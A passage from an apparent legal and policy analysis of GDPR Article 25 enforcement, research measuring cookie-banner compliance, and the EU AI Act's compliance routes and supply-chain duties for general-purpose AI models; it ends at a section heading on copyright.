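Authorities disagree about whether they can penalise a bad design before it has affected anyone's data. In Belgium, the finance ministry required people to create a Microsoft account to read tax documents online. The people who complained had refused, so the ministry had not processed their data in this way, but the Belgian authority still found a breach of Article 25. The Finnish authority issued only a warning to a housing company that asked customers for health data, because the company had not collected any. Michelakaki and Barros Vale group Ireland and Spain with Belgium, and Austria with Finland.

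Spain's highest court has since supported the stricter view on different grounds. In 2019 a prison on Lanzarote asked an employee for his diagnosis and treatment after he missed three days of work, although he had already submitted a medical certificate. He refused, and the prison disciplined him. The Spanish authority penalised the prison service for asking for more data than it needed. A lower court annulled the penalty because the prison had never received the data and so had nothing to process.

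On 26 March 2026 the Supreme Court restored the authority's position. Blanco and Enebral (2026), whose firm represented the authority, report in *The Supreme Court defines the scope of 'processing'* that the court treated the request for data itself as processing. It read the definition of processing together with Articles 5 and 25, and followed a 2022 CJEU ruling. An organisation in Spain therefore has to decide whether it needs a piece of data before asking for it on a form.

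This removes part of the disagreement, since many of the disputed cases involved a refused request. It doesn't cover a system that has not yet made any requests. Article 25 already applies when the hospital buys records software that cannot delete files, but enforcement mostly depends on something going wrong later, because an authority is unlikely to hear about the purchase before a patient complains or there is a data leak.

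### Cost and the length of proceedings

The EDPB's strict reading of cost has had some effect. Bologna airport's whistleblowing application stored reports without encryption. The airport argued that encryption would be too expensive and that only a few technicians had access. The Italian authority rejected both arguments and fined the airport €40,000. Michelakaki and Barros Vale conclude that authorities do not seem sympathetic to companies that cite cost to justify leaving out effective measures.

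The Deutsche Wohnen judgment suggests that the court gave more weight to money already spent than to money saved. The company had spent €4 million and was working on a new system. The court still found a breach, but it reduced the fine partly because of these efforts. An organisation that cannot replace an old system at once therefore has good reason to start early and document its progress.

Several of these cases took so long that the technology had changed before anyone ruled on it.

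| Case | Design or event | Decision | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Wohnen | Archive in use when the GDPR began to apply, May 2018 | June 2026 | 8 years |
| Meta tokens | Video tool launched, July 2017 | December 2024 | 7 years 5 months |
| Russmedia | Advertisement published, August 2018 | December 2025 | 7 years 4 months |
| Bulgarian revenue agency | Media reported the attack, July 2019 | December 2023 | 4 years 5 months |
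| Instagram | Children could not hide contact details until 2019 | September 2022 | About 3 years |
| TikTok | Age checks in the second half of 2020 | September 2023 | About 3 years |

The two CJEU rulings did not end their cases, because national courts still had to apply them. Appeals explain much of the delay in the Deutsche Wohnen case, and disagreement between authorities added about nine months to the Instagram case. Neither factor explains the delay in the Meta token decision. The Irish authority sent its draft to the other authorities in September 2024, nearly six years after Meta reported the breach. It received no objections and adopted the decision three months later.

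Because of such delays, the most detailed decisions describe old systems. A developer who designed access tokens in 2019 could not learn from a decision published in 2024. The delays also affect what evidence a team needs to keep. If an authority asks in 2033 why a service chose a particular age check in 2026, the people who chose it may have left, and the products they compared may no longer exist. A dated record of the alternatives, their error rates and the reasons for rejecting them would take a few hours to write at the time of the choice, but might be impossible to reconstruct later.

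## Measuring whether built systems comply

Enforcement decisions show which faults authorities have penalised, but not how common those faults are, because many cases begin only after a complaint or an attack. Measuring how common they are requires examining many systems in the same way, whether or not anyone has complained. Researchers have done this on a large scale for one part of data protection, how websites and apps ask for consent to tracking.

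A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a login or a shopping basket working, while others let advertising companies recognise the same person on different sites. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on electronic communications, requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service the visitor asked for. Under the GDPR, this consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Websites usually ask for it with a cookie banner.

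These studies therefore measure breaches of the rules on cookies and consent, not breaches of Article 25. A site can break the cookie rules through one programming mistake even though its team took sensible precautions, and a shop with a faultless banner can keep records of its customers' orders far longer than it needs them. A bad banner may be evidence of bad design, but an authority applying Article 25 would also have to consider the risks, the cost and the state of the art, and a program that visits websites cannot assess these.

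### Turning the consent rules into a yes-or-no test

In September 2019 Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, used a program to visit the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom. They examined the banners on 680 sites that used one of five leading consent management platforms. Such a platform is software, often from an outside supplier, that displays the banner and records the visitor's choice. The researchers reduced the law to three conditions that a program could check:

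- The visitor consents by a clear action, such as clicking a button. Scrolling down the page does not count.
- Refusing everything takes as few clicks as accepting everything.
- No optional purpose or advertising company has a pre-ticked box.

Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8%, met all three requirements. About a third counted something other than a clear action, such as visiting the site, as consent. Half had no button for refusing everything, and 56% had pre-ticked boxes.

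The conditions leave out whatever a program cannot easily judge, such as whether the banner explains its purposes clearly. Adding more conditions could only lower the 11.8% figure, so Nouwens and colleagues called it a maximum. This assumes the program did not wrongly fail any sites, for example by missing a button that appeared late. They checked the program by hand on 40 sites for each platform but could not rule out such errors.

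The 2019 test also ignored the colour and size of the buttons, so a site could pass with a bright "Accept" beside a barely legible "Reject". In *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) used a program that scores each button's prominence on properties such as its colour saturation and its contrast with the background. The program treats two buttons as equally prominent if their scores differ by less than 0.5. The researchers chose this limit by looking at how the differences were distributed and inspecting pairs of buttons on either side of it.

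The 0.5 threshold is a judgment, like the online shop's 36 days for backups. The number does not appear in the GDPR, and a court might consider two buttons equally easy to see even if their scores differ by 0.6. Others can dispute the threshold because Nouwens and colleagues published their code and described how they chose it.

Regulators disagree on some questions that a test would have to answer. According to the 2025 study, the French authority says that closing a banner counts as refusing, while the Swedish authority says it does not. A program that applied either view across Europe would misjudge sites in the country that takes the other view.

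### Recording a refusal and acting on it

A cookie banner can offer a fair choice that the website then ignores. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, examined what websites recorded as the visitor's choice. The sites used the Transparency and Consent Framework, an advertising industry standard for passing on that choice. Under this standard, the banner stores the choice as a coded string of text, which advertisers on the page are supposed to check. The researchers used a program that requested the string as an advertiser would.

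The researchers crawled 22,949 websites in September 2019 and found 1,426 with such banners. On 141 of these, about 10%, the string recorded consent before the visitor had done anything. They then tried to refuse consent by hand on 560 sites in languages they spoke, and found no way to refuse on 38 of them. Of the 508 sites where they could test a refusal, 27, or about 5%, recorded consent to all five of the framework's advertising purposes anyway.

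That last count excludes another 34 sites that recorded consent to between one and four purposes after a refusal, because a site might claim a different legal basis for some purposes. Counting pre-selected options as well, Matte and colleagues found at least one problem on 304 of the 560 sites. They called these "suspected" violations because only a court can settle whether a site has broken the law.

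Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, checked which cookies websites actually set. Their procedure works as follows:

1. **Choose the sites.** The researchers took 97,090 popular websites from 15 countries and visited them from German internet addresses, so that each site would treat the program as a European visitor.
2. **Find the banner.** The program looks for parts of the page that appear on a public list used by ad blockers, or that sit in front of everything else. It keeps those with a sentence containing the word "cookie" and a verb, which excludes a footer link labelled "Cookie policy".
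3. **Classify the buttons.** A language model, trained on 2,353 hand-labelled examples, sorts the buttons into accept, reject, close, save, settings and other. The program then clicks each apparent choice and discards it if the banner stays on the screen.
4. **Refuse and keep browsing.** After clicking "reject", the program opens random pages on the site, scrolls to the bottom of each and collects the cookies. It makes separate visits to accept, close the banner, save the default choices and do nothing.
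5. **Classify the cookies.** A second model uses features such as a cookie's name and expiry date to decide whether it serves advertising or analytics, both of which need consent.
6. **Apply the rule.** If the program finds at least two such cookies after a refusal, it reports that the site ignored the visitor's choice.

Of the 16,231 sites where the program found a reject button, 65.4% set these cookies after a refusal. Of the 48,843 sites with a banner, 73.4% set them before the visitor had interacted with it. Some websites claim that a "legitimate interest", another legal basis in the GDPR, lets them track people who refuse. A European taskforce on cookie banners has rejected this claim, and only 16.2% of the sites that ignored a refusal relied on it.

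Matte and colleagues found the problem on 5% of sites, while Bouhoula and colleagues found it on 65%. The two studies are about four years apart and cover different sites, but this does not explain most of the difference. When Bouhoula and colleagues looked only at sites using the same advertising framework, the figure rose to 82%. Bouhoula and colleagues attribute the difference to what each study measured. Matte and colleagues read the stored choice, whereas Bouhoula and colleagues looked at the cookies, and a site can record "refused" correctly and still set advertising cookies.

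An auditor who checked only the consent records would have passed many of these sites. The shop's deletion test avoids this mistake by searching for the records that should have been deleted.

*Share First, Ask Later (or Never?)* (2021) describes an automated search for Android apps that send personal data over the internet before the user has agreed. The researchers worked with a legal scholar to decide which of the receiving companies were controllers, because sending data to a company that only stores it on the developer's behalf may not require consent, even though the traffic looks the same. The researchers found 24,838 apps that sent personal data to controllers without the user's explicit prior consent.

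### How often the tools are wrong

Bouhoula and colleagues measured their software's errors by checking 500 randomly chosen websites by hand. They found 78 that set tracking cookies after a refusal. The software had flagged 54 sites, 49 of them correctly, so about nine in ten of its flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the violations.

If one in ten reported violations is also wrong in the full sample, the share of sites that ignored a refusal falls from 65% to about 59%. Missed violations could raise that share, but it is hard to say by how much. The calculation excludes sites where the software fails to find a reject button, whether or not they respect refusals.

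The researchers could choose which kind of error to make more often. They tested the cookie model on about 3,000 sites with three different limits.

| Tracking cookies needed to flag a site | Share of tracking sites found | Share of flagged sites that were tracking |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| Two | 91.8% | 98.7% |
| Three | 79.0% | 99.3% |

They chose two because they wanted a dependable minimum. A company testing its own website should choose one, since a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of an engineer's time. An authority deciding which sites to inspect could also accept more false alarms, as long as a person checks each site before the authority acts. Bouhoula and colleagues warn that courts and authorities cannot impose fines based directly on the study's results.

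### Whether the gap has narrowed

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest comparison. It used two public web archives to replay old versions of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. It found 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout that period. The number of these banners that let visitors both accept and refuse rose from 73 (2.9%) in 2018 to 760 (30.7%) in 2024, with most of the growth in 2022 and from December 2023 onwards.

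Archived pages are incomplete, and in a manual check of 500 websites the method caught only 53% of the banners. The archives had also accessed the pages from the United States, where some sites show visitors no banner. These problems make it uncertain how common banners were, but they could hardly produce a tenfold increase on the same websites.

The 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues is much larger but covers only August and September 2024. They found banners on 67% of 254,148 websites in 31 countries. On the first screen, 88% of those banners had a button to accept and 45% had one to refuse. Only 15% passed the full test, which required equally prominent accept and refuse buttons, some way to choose between purposes, and no pre-ticked boxes.

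| Study | Date of data | Banners | Share with a way to refuse | Share that passed a fuller test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues (2020) | September 2019 | 680 | 50% on any screen, 13% with as few clicks as accepting | 11.8% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | 2023 | 33,431 | 43% | Not tested |
| Nouwens and colleagues (2025) | August–September 2024 | 169,901 | 45% on the first screen | 15% |
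| Dimova and colleagues | September 2024 | 2,479 | 31% | Not tested |

The rise from 11.8% to 15% over five years is not reliable evidence of progress, because the samples and tests differ. The British figures allow a somewhat fairer comparison. In 2019, 13% of the British sites made refusing as easy as accepting, counted in clicks. In 2024, 42% of British banners had a refuse button on the first screen, and 21% passed the fuller test. The 2019 sample covered only five platforms, so part of the change may come from the choice of sites. Still, the British figures and the archive study together are good evidence that banners have improved and that most still fall short.

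There is much less evidence about whether sites respect a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues found that 55% of sites using Cookiebot, one of the large consent platforms, ignored a refusal, compared with 66% in a study about two years earlier. They describe this as a possible slight improvement.

A better cookie banner is also a poor guide to whether a site respects refusals. Among sites that used tracking cookies, 24% of the most popular sites had no banner, compared with 56% of the least popular. Yet the most popular sites ignored refusals more often, at 70% compared with 57%.

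### What an outsider cannot measure

Researchers can study banners without anyone's permission by visiting the sites, but most of what Article 25 requires happens where visitors cannot see it.

| Question under Article 25 | What an outsider can see | What only an insider can check |
|---|---|---|
| How much data does the service collect? | Form fields and network traffic | Data it buys or works out from other data |
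| What does it use the data for? | The purpose in its privacy policy | The actual use |
| How long does it keep the data? | The period in its privacy policy | Whether records disappear from databases and backups |
| Who can see the data? | Public profiles and default settings | Access by staff and by other parts of the system |

By registering as a child, an outsider could have discovered that Instagram made children's accounts public by default, but no crawler could have found Deutsche Wohnen's archive or measured how much access a Facebook token gave.

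Even network traffic may not show whether companies honor an opt-out. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, sites normally contact advertising companies even when a visitor has opted out. The sites attach a flag that records the refusal and rely on the recipients to discard the data. An outsider can see the flagged data leave but not whether the recipients discard it.

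As a result, a headline about "GDPR compliance" is often about cookie banners, and its figures cannot be applied to the rest of the law. Websites funded by advertising have a financial reason to track people who refuse. A shop earns little from ten-year-old orders, so if it keeps them, neglect is the more likely cause. Neglect could be rarer than deliberate tracking or far more common. To find out, an authority could use its investigative powers to run a test like the shop's deletion test on a random sample of companies and publish how many passed.

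### Why the gaps persist

Money is part of the explanation, because a website that earns more from visitors who consent has a reason to hide the "reject all" button. For their 2020 study, Nouwens and colleagues also asked 40 people in the United States to install a browser extension that showed them different consent banners as they browsed. Removing the button from the first screen raised the probability of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and in 93% of cases participants never went beyond the first screen. The sample was small and mostly students, but the effect was large.

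Banner suppliers also affect compliance. In the 2025 study, platforms supplied at least 67% of banners, and differences between platforms explained 18% of the variation in compliance. Dimova and colleagues found that 55% of Cookiebot's banners included a way to refuse, compared with 27% of banners that websites had built themselves and 13% of those from Cookies Consent, an open-source tool. They add that some platforms steer customers towards less protective designs during set-up, and that some sell tools for testing which design gets the most consent.

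In their 2020 study, Nouwens and colleagues had already noticed that popular set-up tools let a customer treat scrolling as consent even after the customer had indicated that the site had European visitors. They thought this raised serious questions about data protection by design. But a supplier that only sells the software, like the firm that wrote the hospital's records system, may fall outside Article 25. Dimova and colleagues want regulators to reconsider when a platform should share legal responsibility.

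Website owners may also not know what their own sites do. Dimova and colleagues cite interviews in which many owners were unaware of the technologies on their pages and relied on automated scans to comply. An owner who adds a video player or a map may also add its cookies. Bouhoula and colleagues attribute sites' ignoring of refusals to a mixture of ignorance and malice, although the two look the same in a crawl.

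In a 2019 study, Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich interviewed six senior engineers, who often felt little responsibility for privacy or control over it and were frustrated by their dealings with lawyers. Six interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest why a requirement that starts with the legal department may never be implemented. Ari Waldman, the legal scholar who called Article 25 meaningless, has argued that companies often respond to privacy law with policies, assessments and audit trails, which then pass for compliance whether or not the product has changed. The sites that record a refusal and set the cookies anyway fit this description, though some may have done so by mistake.

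Regulators have added to the confusion. Some disagree on whether the accept and refuse buttons must be on the same screen. Dimova and colleagues quote Italian guidance that a visitor's first active choice must always be to give consent and "may never consist in refusing such consent". A company with customers in several countries could follow one authority's guidance and still fall short of another's.

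### What changed after a fine

On 31 December 2021 the French authority, CNIL, penalised Google and Facebook for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. The decision concerned a specific fault that any website owner could check for. Google announced a new banner the following April and introduced it across the EU.

Dimova and colleagues, one of whom works at CNIL, studied whether the fines affected other French websites. They report that the number of compliant sites grew by 16% by March 2022 and by a further 22% by September. They saw no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or after the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. The timing suggests that the fines persuaded website owners who had not been persuaded by the recommendation. However, the French results come from only 81 websites, and cookie banners also improved in other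 countries in 2022.

A threat of enforcement can also work without a fine. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb sent draft complaints to the owners of more than 500 websites that used OneTrust, another large platform, before filing them with authorities. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems. The share of OneTrust banners with a way to refuse rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Because noyb had written to the owners, Dimova and colleagues conclude that the owners probably made the changes without prompting from OneTrust. Banners that websites built themselves improved at a similar pace to platform banners, which also suggests that owners drove the change.

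Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Across 23 countries, Dimova and colleagues found more compliant banners where authorities had handled more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42) and where they had published guidance (0.62). These correlations do not establish causation, since a country where people care about privacy may have both an active authority and careful website owners. Nouwens and colleagues, who studied far more websites, found little evidence in 2025 that guidance or fines had affected compliance.

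The two studies disagree partly because they applied different tests. Dimova and colleagues checked whether a banner offered any way to refuse, and Denmark came first in 2024, with 61%. In the 2025 study, Denmark also had the largest share of banners with a refuse button on the first screen (72%), but only 17% passed the full test, which put it behind eleven other countries.

France shows a similar pattern. After the fines, 63% of French banners had a refuse button on the first screen, more than in any other country except Denmark, but only 23% passed the full test. French refuse buttons had a median prominence score of 0.72, compared with 1.56 for accept buttons, and no country's refuse buttons scored lower. Prominence wasn't measured before the fines, so it is unclear whether refuse buttons became less prominent as they became more common. The figures are consistent with site owners adding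 the button CNIL had fined others for omitting, but making it no more noticeable than they had to.

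## Choosing the route to show that a general-purpose AI model complies

Providers of general-purpose AI models have less specific guidance than French website owners, who could learn from CNIL's fines which fault to look for. The conformity assessment in Article 43 of the AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems, and a model on its own is not a system. Providers don't need an outside body's approval before releasing a model, and they don't sign a declaration of conformity.

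The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models three routes to show that they comply. They can follow a harmonised standard or rely on a code of practice. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The same routes apply to the duties of all these providers under Article 53 and to the additional duties for models with systemic risk under Article 55.

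| Route | What it gives | What it costs | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | A presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | Obtaining the standard and following it | Any provider that wants legal certainty, once such a standard exists |
| Code of practice | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption | Adopting the code's measures and keeping evidence of them | Providers whose own practice is already close to the code |
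| Alternative adequate means | A free choice of measures | Building a case from scratch and defending it before the Commission | Providers with an unusual model or a firm objection to the code |

Suppose a provider has to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a harmonised standard prescribed a test and the provider ran it properly, the AI Office would have to assume that the provider had done enough unless the Office could show otherwise. A provider that used a test described in a code of practice would have a recognised basis for its choice, but the AI Office could still ask whether the test was adequate for this model. A provider that invented its own test would first have to explain why the test should be trusted. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that such a provider compare its measures with those in the Code of Practice and explain any gaps.

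The third route lets the provider release the model before the Commission decides whether its case for compliance is good enough. The Act sets no deadline for that decision, so the provider could sell the model for years without knowing the outcome. The second route is formally temporary, because Article 53 lets providers rely on codes of practice only until a harmonised standard is published.

### The state of the standards

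By October 2026, only one harmonised standard existed under the AI Act, and it was not for general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, which the Commission had set only two months earlier.

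The European Commission lists ten areas in its request, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standard adopted so far, EN 18286, covers quality management, the internal rules and records a company uses to control its work. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. The standard had no legal effect until that citation.

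CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, which makes it mainly a process standard, like ISO 31700-1 for consumer products. A company could keep excellent records of how it built a recruitment tool without making the tool accurate. EN 18286 also gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, on the quality management of high-risk systems. A provider of a general-purpose model may find the standard useful for organising its work, but gets no presumption of conformity with its duties under Articles 53 and 55. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, doesn't give that presumption either. The European Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line even with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

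Under Article 40, the Commission could request a standard for general-purpose models, and following it would bring the same presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one. It refers providers to the Code of Practice, which it presents as comparable to a standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only a standard brings the presumption.

If the Commission requested a standard, it would take years to produce. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025) explains the process. Experts nominated by national standards bodies write a draft, without pay from CEN and CENELEC. The national bodies comment on the draft, often asking for opposite changes, and later vote on it. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and the Commission checks it before citing it. If a working group cannot resolve a dispute, it may drop the disputed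 material, which leaves a standard that covers less than the Commission asked for.

Nearly 41 months passed between the 2023 request and the first citation. At that pace, a request made in January 2027 would lead to a first standard for general-purpose models in about June 2030. A committee with some experience of AI might work faster, but it would be describing models that change from month to month.

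The result might not contain the numerical limits engineers would like. Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where a standard can set a limit for lead in parts per million and a laboratory can test a sample. They doubt that experts could agree on similar limits for high-risk AI, because the field is too diverse and has no long record of experience. General-purpose models are newer and have even more varied uses, so agreeing on limits for them is probably harder still.

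It also matters who writes a standard. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards and that the public cannot see who the experts work for. The European Commission replied that its officials attend the meetings as observers and that it can refuse to cite a standard. But it is not allowed to interfere in the technical content, and it had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The problem could be worse for general-purpose models, because the few companies that build the most capable ones have much of the expertise on them.

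### Fallbacks the Commission cannot use yet

The Act gives the Commission ways to act when standards or codes fall short, but the Commission cannot currently use any of them for general-purpose models.

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, and a provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard. Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt them only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. It has not requested a standard for general-purpose models, so it cannot adopt common specifications for them. By relying on the Code, the Commission has put off both. Even for high-risk systems, where CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, legislators chose to postpone the duties.

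Article 56 allows the Commission to set common rules as a fallback. These binding rules would specify how to carry out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could have set them if no code had been ready by August 2025, but a code was ready in July 2025 and the Commission endorsed it. The Commission can still set them if the AI Office decides that the code is inadequate.

The AI Act originally also let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The GDPR contains a similar power for codes of conduct. Legislators removed the AI Act's power in July 2026. According to a recital in the amending regulation, formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish its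 assessment. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, but according to the same recital, providers should be able to rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### Whether a weak legal benefit will put providers off

Experience with GDPR certification suggests that uptake of the Code will be low, because providers that follow it likewise take on commitments without gaining a presumption of conformity.

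The comparison fails because model providers that stay out of the Code face more pressure than businesses that go without a certificate. A shop without a certificate doesn't have to explain why, and may never hear from an authority. A model provider outside the Code must still do the work of showing that its alternative is adequate. There are also few providers of the most capable models and one regulator, which can easily see who has not signed. These pressures may explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025 despite its weak legal benefit.

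Model providers also sell to businesses, so the cloud industry's code of conduct, which attracted many services, is a closer parallel than GDPR certification. The lesson about weak benefits may still hold for smaller providers, because their models carry no systemic risk and the AI Office is less likely to notice if they don't take part.

### When the model goes into a high-risk system

A company uses another developer's general-purpose model to build a tool that reads chest scans, and sells the tool to a hospital. The model needs no conformity assessment, but the tool does, because it is a medical device and a high-risk AI system. The company must show that the whole tool meets the AI Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, logging and human oversight, even though it did not build the model that interprets the scans.

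A system's use determines who checks it before sale. Governments authorise outside testing bodies, which the EU calls notified bodies, to do this work.

| Product | Who checks it before sale | Who supervises it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Its provider | The AI Office |
| The chest-scan tool | A notified body, as part of the medical device assessment | A national authority |
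| A tool that ranks job applicants, built on another company's model | The tool's provider | A national authority |
| Software that reads shoppers' emotions from their faces, sold by the model's own developer | A notified body acting for the Commission, unless the developer has followed harmonised standards for all the requirements | The AI Office |

A company cannot complete these checks on its own if it knows little about the model inside its product. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required model providers to give companies that build on their models documentation of what the model can and cannot do. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

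Article 25 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 25 of the GDPR, will impose a stronger duty. The seller of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The help must be enough for the seller to comply fully with the Act. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), expressly include AI models among the things a supplier may provide and add a fine for breaching this duty.

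The Act doesn't specify what such an agreement should contain in a particular case. The scan company would want to know how the model performs on medical images and which errors its developer has already seen. It would also want advance notice of updates, because if the developer runs the model on its own servers and replaces it, the hospital is no longer using exactly the tool that the notified body assessed. In a useful agreement, the developer might promise 90 days' notice and access to the new version, so that the company can rerun its 2,000 test scans before the switch. Both numbers are invented, and real ones would need a justification, as the online shop's retention periods do.

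Some information may be impossible to hand over in a useful form. The Act requires high-risk systems that involve training a model to be developed with data that meet quality criteria. The scan company can document the images it used to adapt the model, but it has no access to the billions of words and pictures the developer first trained it on. The Act doesn't specify how far the company must look into that earlier training.

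The duty to make a written agreement is also difficult to apply to open models. Free and open-source components are exempt from the duty, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open-source. A developer that puts a model online for anyone to download may not know that a medical company has used it, in which case it could not sign an agreement with that company. The amendments leave this problem unresolved.

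Article 25 also makes a company the provider of a new system if it turns someone else's finished system into a high-risk one, for example by making a general chatbot rank job applicants. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system. A chatbot company could therefore avoid these duties by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and the recruiter would have to prove the tool's compliance with little help. The exception does not appear in the paragraph on written agreements, so a company that sells a model for use in a high-risk tool cannot rely on it in the same way.

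### Assessments on the Commission's behalf

The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office responsible for assessing some systems before they go on sale, but the Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider pays these bodies directly.

The rule covers few products. It applies to high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and fall under the AI Office's supervision. These are either systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the general-purpose model inside, or systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Article 75 excludes AI in regulated products such as medical devices from the first group. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones currently involve notified bodies, according to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation. In the first group,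 the rule therefore mainly covers products like the software that reads shoppers' emotions.

Even then, the notified body assesses the emotion-reading system, not the model itself. The assessment would not cover a chatbot, a tutoring service or a programming assistant that runs on the same model, so it is not official approval of the model.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. They delayed the rules for high-risk systems, including the supply-chain duties in Article 25, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

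| Date | What applies | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 |
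| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

The rules for high-risk systems were delayed partly because standards were missing. Providers of general-purpose models got no extra time, although they have no standard either. The difference is defensible, because these providers have had the Code since 2025 and makers of high-risk systems had nothing equivalent. But it means the companies with the least settled technical guidance were among the first to face enforcement.

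Because of the order of the dates, the scan company can already ask the model's developer for the documentation that Article 53 requires, unless the developer is exempt, but it cannot invoke the duty to agree on testing access until August 2028. The company would be sensible to negotiate that access now. If it waits, it may finish its product and then find that the developer sees no reason to help.

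Systems on sale before the new dates need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Replacing the model inside a tool would probably count as a significant change, but the amendments do not specify this.

### What changes when the law binds the maker

The AI Act places duties directly on the developer of a general-purpose AI model, whereas Article 25 of the GDPR does not cover the maker of the hospital's records software. The developer therefore cannot tell the AI Office that its customers are responsible for meeting those duties.

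Customers also gain a firmer basis for their requests than the market pressure the GDPR relies on. A small medical company has little power over a developer whose model thousands of others use, but from 2028 it can cite a legal duty when it asks for test access. It may still have to accept the developer's standard contract, because the Act requires an agreement but leaves the terms to the two sides.

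The comparison with data protection fails when someone has to judge whether the technology suits its purpose, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The model's developer can test whether it follows instructions, invents facts or helps with dangerous tasks, and tell customers the results. But the developer cannot know how often the model will miss a small tumour on images from a particular hospital's scanner. A company that uses the model to read those scans has to measure that itself.

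## Turning the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models into measures

The scan company can test the model on its own images more effectively if the model's developer shares what it already knows. Article 53 requires the developer to do this. The Code of Practice turns this duty and most of the AI Act's other duties for general-purpose models into 12 commitments and 40 measures. Each commitment restates a legal duty in a few lines, and the measures under it describe what the developer will do to meet it.

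Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the Code. According to the European Commission, the process began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 (Jackson, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, 2025) but came out on 10 July. Zacherl, one of the thirteen experts, keeps an unofficial copy of the full text online (*Code of Practice*, 2025).

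The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, but it contains ten of the commitments and 32 of the measures. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update that threshold.

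### Documentation for customers and regulators

A provider must document its model by the time it places it on the market. It can use the Code's Model Documentation Form, which covers licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The form shows whether each item is for companies that build on the model, the AI Office or national authorities. The AI Office must request its items, stating the legal basis and purpose of the request. The provider updates the documentation when the model changes and keeps old versions for ten years after the model's release.

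These duties are easy to check, because an auditor can see whether a field is empty or an old version is missing. But the form lists topics without setting a standard for the answers. A developer could truthfully describe its model's intended use as "general assistance", and the scan company would learn nothing about chest images. The company can ask for whatever else it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act. The developer normally has 14 days to answer but can protect its trade secrets.

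OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists model documentation, safety information and usage policies among the resources the company offers customers. Its customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, adds that customers are responsible for assessing and meeting their own legal obligations.

### Copyright and the summary of training content

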